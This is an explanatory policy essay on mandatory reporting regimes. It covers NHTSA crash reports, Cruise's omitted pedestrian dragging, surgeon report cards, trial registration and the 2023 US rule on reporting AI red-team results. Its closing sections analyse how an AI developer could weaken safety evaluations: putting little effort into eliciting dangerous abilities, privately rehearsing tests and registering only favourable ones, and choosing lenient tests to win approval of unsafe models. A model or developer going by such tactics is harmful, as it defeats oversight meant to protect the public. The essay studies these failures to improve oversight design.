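NHTSA published its first data in June 2022, covering reports received up to 15 May. Twelve companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on those systems. Tesla accounted for 273. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* lists 90 for Honda (including Acura), 10 for Subaru and five or fewer for every other brand.

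Tesla reported about three times as many crashes involving its system as Honda did, but the gap looks far larger when fleet size is taken into account. Tesla had about 830,000 cars with such systems on the road and Honda said it had about six million, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Says 273 Teslas With Automated Driving Systems Have Crashed*. That is about 329 reported crashes per million cars for Tesla and 15 for Honda, a ratio of about 22 to 1.

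But neither comparison is reliable. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size, and Tesla owners may have used driver assistance much more than Honda owners.

The companies also differed in how many crashes they learned about. Some cars send data to the manufacturer within moments of a crash. Other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner complains, perhaps weeks later, and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warned that a company with better data links may report more crashes for this reason alone, and that the figures "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes".

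If both fleets had crashed at Tesla's reported rate per car, Honda would have had about 1,970 reportable crashes and learned of 90, or fewer than one in twenty. That share is low but conceivable for a company relying on complaints, and differences in use could also explain part of the gap. The reports don't show how much of the gap comes from worse driving, heavier use or better detection.

Fatal crashes are harder to miss than minor ones, but a manufacturer still has to know that driver assistance was on, which a police officer at the scene may be unable to tell. By late 2024, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported, according to Engadget. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had criticised California's count, told Reuters that Tesla's larger fleet and better real-time data could inflate its share.

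The order gives carmakers a reason not to improve their crash monitoring, because a carmaker that does so will report more crashes and probably get worse headlines. The order defines notice of a crash broadly, to include news stories, lawsuits and unverified complaints, but a company that has filed a report does not have to look for further details. It is unknown whether any carmaker has held back on monitoring for this reason, and there are strong commercial reasons to fit data links anyway. The problem is smaller for driverless cars, which usually carry many sensors and belong to the company that runs them.

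The 2022 figures also had more ordinary gaps. Companies reported the severity of injuries for only 98 of the 392 crashes, and 11 of those 98 involved a death or serious injury. NHTSA left another fatal crash out of its chart because the field for the type of system was blank.

In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage to the reports. It refused, saying that it had not designed the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and could ask for mileage when it investigated a company. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find defects, since one bad crash can reveal a fault whatever the mileage. But the monthly public files still look like a ranking of companies, despite a warning not to read them that way.

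### What companies may withhold

Companies can claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. They must justify each claim, and NHTSA still sees the full text. The public sees a redaction mark until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim.

These three fields are probably the most useful ones for outsiders. They need the version to check whether an update fixed a fault. Without the narrative, a report may show that a car hit something at 40 mph but not why.

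Tesla has used this option for fatal crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths from the federal filings and again raised the problem of redacted records.

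### The Cruise report of October 2023

Cruise, by contrast, reported a crash but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the impact but omitted the dragging, even though the company's monitoring had worked. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff who met officials the day after the crash knew, or should have known, about the dragging.

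The omission became known because several agencies were looking at the same crash. California's DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV obtained the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

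Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and two months later it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The civil penalty was about 1% of the $139 million maximum that NHTSA now states for a related series of violations. Losing the permits almost certainly cost the company more.

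Cruise had filed a report when one was required, so a tally of crashes would have counted this one correctly. The missing facts belonged in the narrative, a field that companies may ask to keep from the public. A similar omission would be much harder to catch in a crash with no bystanders, no camera footage and no second agency involved. Commenters have since proposed independent verification of reports, but NHTSA rejected the idea in 2026 because verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. It said it instead compares the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints.

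### Investigations, recalls and rates

The order has given NHTSA information it previously lacked. Before 2021, the agency relied on press coverage, owners' complaints and whatever companies volunteered. It now expects about 3,700 reports of driver-assistance crashes and 5,400 of automated-driving crashes a year. In a comment to the agency, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with these systems.

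Some reports led directly to action. In the first year, companies reported 130 crashes of cars with automated driving systems, and one crash of a prototype led to a software recall. NHTSA then questioned whether the fix was adequate, according to its *Summary Report* (2022) on those systems. Engadget notes that by late 2024 the agency had used the data in investigations of crashes involving six companies. This is good evidence that the reports helped officials find faults, but much weaker evidence that the order made companies test more carefully, because NHTSA required the main developers to start reporting at the same time, which left no obvious comparison group.

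Researchers can also study the crashes without knowing the mileage. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted 1,493 automated-driving crashes by what the car was doing just before the crash. This can show which manoeuvres most often precede crashes, though a manoeuvre may rank high only because cars perform it often.

To calculate a crash rate, researchers need mileage from the companies. Waymo publishes its driverless miles, and its own researchers have combined them with the federal crash reports. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They adjusted the human figures for where in each city Waymo drove,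 which partly addresses the easy-miles problem. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the federal files, but the mileage comes from Waymo.

Tesla's crash rate is harder to calculate. Its October 2026 safety report claimed no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide. That mileage excludes cars with safety monitors aboard, while the 43 robotaxi reports in the federal file include them. Dividing the number of reports by that mileage would overstate the crash rate, and the federal file doesn't give the mileage for all the cars it covers.

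## Surgeon report cards and clinical trial registration

Nobody has measured whether California's disengagement count or the federal crash order changed how companies tested their cars. Medical researchers have had better data for studying such effects. Some American states published the death rates of surgeons' patients while neighbouring states did not, and insurance records covered patients whether or not they had surgery. Researchers running large drug trials also began registering them in advance at around the same time, so trials from before and after the change could be compared.

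### Death rates for bypass surgery

In December 1990 New York's health department published each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery. It added death rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for both hospitals and surgeons that November. Supporters of these "report cards" hoped that patients would find better surgeons and that weak hospitals would improve. Sceptics expected surgeons to turn away the sickest patients.

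*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested both predictions with 1987–94 records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for the elderly. It compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards began with the change in all other states over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend the states shared. As a check, the study repeated the main analysis using only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison.

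The study measured how sick patients were mainly by the total paid for their hospital stays in the year before admission. It followed bypass patients and heart attack patients. Surgeons could choose their bypass patients, because most bypass operations are planned. Hospitals had little choice over heart attack patients, who arrive as emergencies and usually stay at the first hospital they reach. If surgeons were avoiding sicker patients, the bypass patients should have become healthier while the heart attack patients did not.

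| Average hospital spending in the year before admission | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, three neighbouring states | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, three neighbouring states | $3,055 | $3,318 | +8.6% |
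| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

After adjusting for the type of hospital, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the report cards lowered the severity of illness among bypass patients by about 4% to 5% by this measure. They found no such fall among heart attack patients.

The effect on health depended on how sick patients already were. Heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass, but the entire increase was among those who had not been in hospital the year before, and they had only a small drop in readmissions for heart failure. Sicker patients were no more likely to get a bypass and became less likely to get angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon. Compared with the healthier group, their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, against an overall rate of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks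 rose by about half a point. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not rise significantly in the other.

The economists concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards did more harm than good, although some patients went to hospitals better suited to them. Severely ill heart attack patients, for example, increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which the economists used as a rough marker of quality.

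Only two states had report cards of this kind, so an unrelated change in either could explain part of the result. The shift towards healthier bypass patients and the extra heart failure among sicker patients both remained after a check for trends already under way. The results also fit a survey that the paper cites, in which 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

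### Why surgeons could still gain by avoiding hard cases

New York and Pennsylvania had foreseen the problem and used risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's deaths with the number a statistical model predicts for patients with the same recorded characteristics. The model predicts more deaths for a surgeon who takes on sicker patients, which in principle removes the reward for turning them away.

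The adjustment works only for what the model can see. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients, the model predicts three deaths and three die, so the surgeon's score is exactly average. Ten more patients ask for surgery. The model gives each a 10% risk because they have diabetes, but the surgeon can tell that their diabetes is unusually severe and puts the risk at 20%. Operating on all ten would add one predicted death and about two real ones. The total would be five deaths against four predicted, 25% worse than average, with no lapse in skill. (These numbers are invented.)

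Dranove and colleagues give two more reasons for surgeons to avoid sick patients, which apply even if the risk-adjustment model includes everything the surgeon knows about the patient. Skill probably matters most in difficult operations, so a weak surgeon who sticks to easy ones will be hard to tell from a good one. The scores also depend heavily on luck. With three expected deaths, chance alone moves the count by nearly two either way, and sick patients make the swings larger. A surgeon who fears landing at the bottom of a published ranking therefore has reason to avoid sick patients even if the adjustment is right on average.

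### Did the operation become safer?

Deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York once the report cards began, and several researchers credited them. In a 1998 comparison, Peterson and others estimated that the report cards lowered the rate of death within 30 days by 0.7 percentage points. Such an effect is plausible because a case study described a hospital that changed its care after a poor rating, and highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share.

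Dranove and colleagues reproduced the improvement when they looked only at people who had a bypass. Deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. They attributed this to surgeons operating on healthier people. Earlier researchers had studied only people who received the operation, so they could not see what happened to those who did not.

Their data don't fully settle this. Deaths fell about as much after they separated bypass patients by whether the patients had been in hospital the year before. If selection caused the fall, surgeons must have chosen patients largely on things the insurance records didn't show. That is quite possible, since surgeons examine their patients, but better surgery would produce the same pattern. The evidence of harm also comes from heart attack patients, who accounted for only about a quarter of elderly bypass operations. Bypass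 surgery may have improved for the people who got it while sicker heart attack patients did worse.

Evidence from elsewhere gives little support for large gains. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a 2016 systematic review, includes a study of Cleveland, where a local programme published hospital results. Mortality fell there, but the decline was statistically indistinguishable from that in the rest of Ohio, so the fall alone is not evidence that the programme worked.

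Publication itself may drive the behaviour. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post on research by Chen and Meinecke, concludes that report cards affect both quality and patient selection only when the public can see them. If so, an agency that keeps results confidential would avoid some of the patient selection but might also lose the improvement in quality.

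What report cards count also matters. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness, so a hospital could not leave a heart attack patient out of its figures by declining to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that providers in those states were selecting patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points. However, the two states used cruder data, and the researchers had not expected their reports to influence doctors much. The researchers still recommended testing this design because it gives providers less opportunity to choose their patients.

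### New York excludes patients in shock

New York also published death rates for percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), the family of procedures that includes angioplasty. Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood, are among the most likely to die whatever the doctor does. In 2006 the state stopped counting them in its published rates because of concern that doctors were withholding treatment to protect their figures (Periop Leader, 2016). In 2010 it also excluded some patients with cardiac arrest and coma, according to *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017).

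If public reporting discouraged doctors from treating a group of patients, excluding that group from the reports should have led to more treatment. McCabe, a cardiologist, and his colleagues tested this using data on 45,977 heart attack patients with shock, a quarter of them in New York. They compared New York with four states that either had no such exclusion or did not require public reporting, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that shock patients in New York were 28% more likely to receive PCI after the change than before, compared with a 9% rise in the other four states. Deaths among New York's shock patients fell by 24%.

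A smaller study points less clearly to the exclusion. Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, also examined treatment before and after the change, which they date to 2008. Healio (2016) gives their PCI rates for 2,126 matched patients from New York and Michigan:

| Shock patients receiving PCI | 2002–05 | 2006–07 | 2008 and later |
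|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rate rose by 9.6 percentage points and Michigan's by 16.6, so this comparison does not suggest that the exclusion increased treatment beyond the general trend. McCabe's study deserves more weight because it was far larger and used four states, but the conflict shows how much the result can depend on the choice of comparison state.

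Relabelling could also explain some of the change. Once shock patients no longer counted in the report cards, doctors had a reason to record borderline patients as being in shock. Those patients would be less ill than other shock patients, so adding them would tend to raise the group's treatment rate and lower its death rate even if nobody received different care.

Both studies found that New York still treated shock patients less often than the comparison states did. Zimmet, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, took this to mean that public reporting still made doctors reluctant to treat the highest-risk patients. That may be right, but *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (2025) calls the reasons for lower treatment rates in reporting states "speculative".

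### Registering trials before the results are known

Surgeons can improve their published figures by choosing which patients to treat, and researchers running a drug trial can improve theirs after the trial by choosing which result to present. A heart trial may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one outcome, and a trial records 20 independent outcomes, the chance that the drug looks beneficial on at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

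Registration is meant to prevent this. Before they know the results, researchers declare in a public registry their primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment. The United States created its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law, and major medical journals later refused to publish unregistered trials.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the federal National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

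The best evidence that registration contributed is that 12 of those 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the declared primary outcome. Without a declared primary outcome, the researchers could have presented nearly half of the trials as successes, close to the earlier share.

The comparison still can't isolate the effect of registration, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Every unregistered trial came before every registered one, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, which counts against the idea that later trials tested new drugs against stronger alternatives. Drug companies helped support 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should have produced more positive results, not fewer. But ordinary heart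 care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI had become much more involved in running trials.

The outcomes had changed too, but this seems to explain little of the decline. Many of the earlier trials measured blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to change than rates of heart attack or death. In a rough sort of the trials listed in the paper, among those whose primary outcome was an event such as a death, stroke or heart attack, about seven of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

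Some of the registrations also came late. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its researchers had entered it before publication. Of the 25 later trials, 12 had begun by 1996, before the law that created the registry, so their researchers can't have registered their outcomes there before starting. Null results are common in very large trials anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 analysis of 120 such trials, found that only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody knows how much.

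### Results that never appear

Registration shows that a trial exists, but the public also needs the results. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of certain drug and medical device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. The requirement excludes phase 1 trials, the early tests of a drug in people, and small feasibility studies of devices, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

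Many sponsors don't post their results as required. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated in April 2026 that 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the requirement had no results posted. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers (FDA, 2026). The announcement doesn't include the years of the trials or an earlier figure, so we can't tell from it whether compliance is improving.

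The risk of punishment is small. By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. As of July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fine against any of the eight recipients. The agency sent two more notices in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

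Even so, the requirement seems to have some effect. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, a 2025 study, found posted results for 46% of 1,091 university trials. It cites 77% for trials that the law or a federal funder required to report, and suggests that mandates increase reporting even without fines. The two figures come from different studies of different trials, so the gap is only suggestive.

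Sponsors can also avoid the deadline, which runs from a trial's completion. Some researchers have left finished trials marked "ongoing" indefinitely to avoid posting results, according to earlier work cited in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*.

### What carries over to AI testing

An agency could risk-adjust an AI model's failure rate by accounting for the difficulty of its tests, as it could adjust a car's for the type of road. Risk adjustment would have the same problem here as with surgeons, because the developer knows better than the agency which hard-looking tests its model will pass. Reporting by illness suggests a better design, in which someone other than the developer chooses the tests and the developer must report on all of them. If the developer left out the hard ones, the gap would be visible.

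Measuring selection would be much harder in AI than it was in medicine. When a surgeon declined to operate, the patient still went to a hospital, an insurer still paid, and the government still recorded any death. Dranove and colleagues could therefore study what happened when surgeons declined to operate. If a developer decides not to run an evaluation, there may be no record that anyone considered it, and a dangerous ability that the test would have revealed might be discovered only after release or not at all.

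Before starting an evaluation, developers could register the tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous, much as researchers register clinical trials. This would make it harder to redefine success after seeing the results. It would also make it possible to count missing results. If sponsors had not registered their trials, the FDA could not have estimated that 29.6% of results were missing.

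A developer can rehearse an evaluation before registering it more easily than a drug company can rehearse a large trial, which takes years and involves many hospitals and patients. Some AI evaluations take only hours, so a developer could run several versions privately and register only the one whose result it liked. An outside body would need access to the developer's internal test logs to detect this.

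A drug company wants to find an effect, and registration makes it harder to get one by luck. But an AI developer testing for a dangerous ability would usually prefer to find nothing, and it can get that result by putting little effort into eliciting the ability. Declaring in advance what it will measure does not prevent this, so the developer would also have to commit to the tools and testing time it will use, and someone would have to check that it used them.

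## The US rule on reporting red-team results

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect red-team results from companies building the most powerful AI models. The order, which lasted less than fifteen months, made companies report test results but let them decide which tests to run. Economists had shown in the 1980s how such a disclosure law can lead to less testing.

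### What companies had to report

According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the duty covered developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such use. Companies had to tell the government about:

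- their training plans, and how they protected training from attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The duty to report depended on computing power, so a company had to report even if nothing had gone wrong. Until the department set other thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too. The smallest cluster covered, running at its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

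The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024).

Under the proposal, a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to within six months, would notify the bureau every quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company that stopped such training would have to confirm this every quarter for the next seven quarters, so officials would notice a missing report.

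The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also said that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the computing threshold. It promised to keep companies' answers confidential, so the public would not have seen any test results.

### Reporting tests without having to run them

The order set out two stages for reporting red-team results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four hazards: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Once the guidance existed, companies would report results from tests based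 on it.

NIST's guidance would not have changed this. The order described it as guidelines "to enable" developers to carry out red-teaming, and the reporting section did not require developers to follow it.

The proposed rule was vaguer. Its introduction repeated the phrase "has conducted" and the list of hazards, but the regulation itself mentioned only "relevant AI red-team testing". In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, asked the bureau to restore the list so that companies would report on these hazards "in cases where the developer has conducted relevant evaluations". METR evidently didn't think the rule required the tests.

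Some summaries of the order went further than its text. The law firm Covington wrote in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the order "requires red-teaming". The White House more carefully described a duty to share the results of whatever tests exist, writing in its fact sheet that companies "must share the results of all red-team safety tests" (quoted in The CyberWire's *Red teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI executive order*).

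The proposal let the bureau ask questions beyond the listed topics, so the bureau could still have asked a company which hazards it had never tested for. But nothing in the proposal penalised a company for answering that it had tested for none. The listed topics also didn't include how much effort a company put into a test.

### What the comments objected to

Trade groups objected mainly to the paperwork. The bureau had estimated 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. In their 2024 comments, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called this estimate far too low and asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked for annual reports. All three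 groups wanted protection from freedom-of-information requests, and SIIA and CCIA thought email was too insecure for such sensitive material.

The think tank ITIF argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that reporting requirements could discourage volunteers from taking part in open-source projects.

None of the three trade groups argued that the rule would discourage testing, although that argument would have helped their case. This is only weak evidence that their members expected no such effect, because a trade group may not want to tell a regulator that its members would test less to avoid reporting the results.

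Safety groups wanted the bureau to ask for more. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed that companies submit raw data, unusual results and anonymous profiles of the testers. In its example, a model makes 100 biologists 10% better on average at developing a weapon. Ten of them could have become 20% better without the average showing it, and those ten may matter most. For several kinds of test, METR suggested that the bureau also ask how much time, how many attempts and which tools were allowed, and whether developers had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Officials could have used those details to recognise a weak test.

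Other comments addressed the timing and honesty of companies' reports. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that quarterly reports might miss sudden advances, and Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* proposed that companies report the most urgent advances within five days. Both groups, like the Future of Life Institute, wanted employees to have their own channel to the bureau.

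### From a duty to a voluntary scheme

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded the order the rule was meant to carry out. He called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive. The January 2024 survey was probably the only one companies had to answer.

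The Trump administration became more interested in testing in 2026, after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary. Companies may give the government confidential access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

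The order rules out using this framework to create "a mandatory governmental licensing" system, as quoted in NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It also doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). As of early October 2026, no federal duty to report AI test results appears to have replaced the one Trump rescinded.

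Some observers doubt that companies could refuse in practice. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the scheme "de facto mandatory". But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department for security testing before the order, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials with access to a model can run tests that its developer didn't choose, whereas the 2023 duty gave them only the company's own results.

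### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

A seller that must publish any test result can avoid publishing a bad one by not testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that mandatory disclosure can therefore produce less information than voluntary disclosure. They wrote that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

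Suppose a product is equally likely to work or not, and is worth 100 to buyers if it works and 0 if it doesn't. At first, neither the seller nor the buyers know whether it works. A test that costs the seller 10 would show whether it does. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

If disclosure is compulsory and the government enforces it, buyers know that a seller who publishes no result hasn't tested, so they pay 50 for the product. A seller who tests gets 100 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 50, but pays 10 for the test. That leaves 40, so the seller does better not to test.

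If disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller may have tested the product and hidden a bad result. Suppose buyers still paid 50 when a seller reported no result. A seller could then test, charge 100 if the product worked, and stay silent and collect 50 if it didn't. The seller would average 65 after paying for the test, so every seller would want to test. Buyers would realise that silence meant a bad result and stop paying for products without a reported result.

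| Rule and buyers' beliefs | Seller tests | Seller doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory; silence proves there was no test | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40 | 50 |
| Voluntary; buyers trust silent sellers | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 65 | 50 |
| Voluntary; buyers assume silent sellers are hiding a fault | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40 | 0 |

Testing is profitable under the voluntary rule whichever belief buyers hold. It is also profitable for any price between 0 and 50 that buyers might pay when a developer reports no results, as long as the test costs less than 25.

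The result depends on enforcement. If companies can hide bad results from the government without much risk, buyers will be suspicious of companies that report nothing under a compulsory rule too. Companies will then have a reason to test again, but some bad results will stay hidden.

In this example the test only shows which products work and doesn't improve any of them, so skipping it saves money and does no harm. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, also considered information that people can use. Suppose buyers who know about a fault can work around it, which makes a faulty product worth 30 to them. Under compulsory disclosure, a seller who tests averages 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 55, compared with 50 for an untested product. The seller tests because the result is worth 15 on average and costs 10.

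Shavell concluded that a duty to disclose gives sellers about the right incentive to gather information, while voluntary disclosure makes them gather too much. He was less favourable to a duty for buyers. For example, an oil company that had to tell a landowner about any oil it found before buying the land would have little reason to survey it.

Much of the value of an AI safety test goes to people who aren't the developer's customers. A customer who uses a model to write software may pay the same whether or not the model could also help somebody make a biological weapon. If so, the developer gains little from finding out and will test less than the public would want. Most of the hazards named in the 2023 order could hurt people who have never used the model.

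### A true report of a lenient test

Disclosure rules can also fail when companies do test. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant but must report the findings honestly. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and can get one 60% of the time by choosing the right investigation.

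An AI developer seeking approval could do the same. For example, 30 out of 100 models might be safe. The regulator knows this proportion but can't tell which models are safe, and it approves only models that are at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, it would approve none. A perfect test would pass only the 30 safe models.

The developer does best with a test that passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A model that passes is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 60 that pass.

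| Test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is safe | Models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| Lenient | 30 | 30 | 50% | 60 |
| Too lenient | 30 | 35 | 46% | 0 |

No test can get more than 60 models approved, because at least half of the approved models must be safe and only 30 models are safe.

Every report in this example is true, yet the regulator makes as many mistakes as it would without any test. With no test, it wrongly refuses 30 safe models. With the lenient test, it wrongly approves 30 unsafe ones. If unsafe approvals do more damage than wrongful refusals, the regulator should set a higher standard. If it required a 90% chance of safety, the developer could get at most about 33 models in 100 approved (0.3 ÷ 0.9), and only about three of the 70 unsafe models would be among them.

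For AI models, a test with little elicitation could be lenient in this way, missing the danger in three of every seven dangerous models.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the regulator knows how lenient the test is. If officials mistook the lenient test for a perfect one, they would think all 60 approved models were safe. The developer could then choose an even weaker test and get more models approved. This is a good reason to collect the details about effort that METR suggested.

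The model also assumes honest reporting. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this by giving the sender some chance of replacing the official report with a message of its choice. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer would report a pass whatever the test found. To keep its approvals, the developer must choose a stricter test that passes only two in seven unsafe models. If the chance of a false report is above three in seven, the developer can't persuade the regulator even with a perfect test.

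A real developer also wouldn't know exactly how sceptical the regulator was. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, anywhere from 20% to 70% of defendants could be guilty. Suppose an AI developer guessed that the regulator believed 30% of models were safe, but the regulator actually believed 20% were. The regulator would then consider a model that passed the lenient test only 37% likely to be safe, and would refuse them all. A cautious developer would therefore choose a stricter test than the original theoretical model predicts.

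### Did the order reduce testing?

No study appears to have measured how the 2023 order affected testing. Such a study would be hard to do now because the order was short-lived, few if any models in use had crossed the threshold when the bureau proposed its rule, and the survey answers are confidential.

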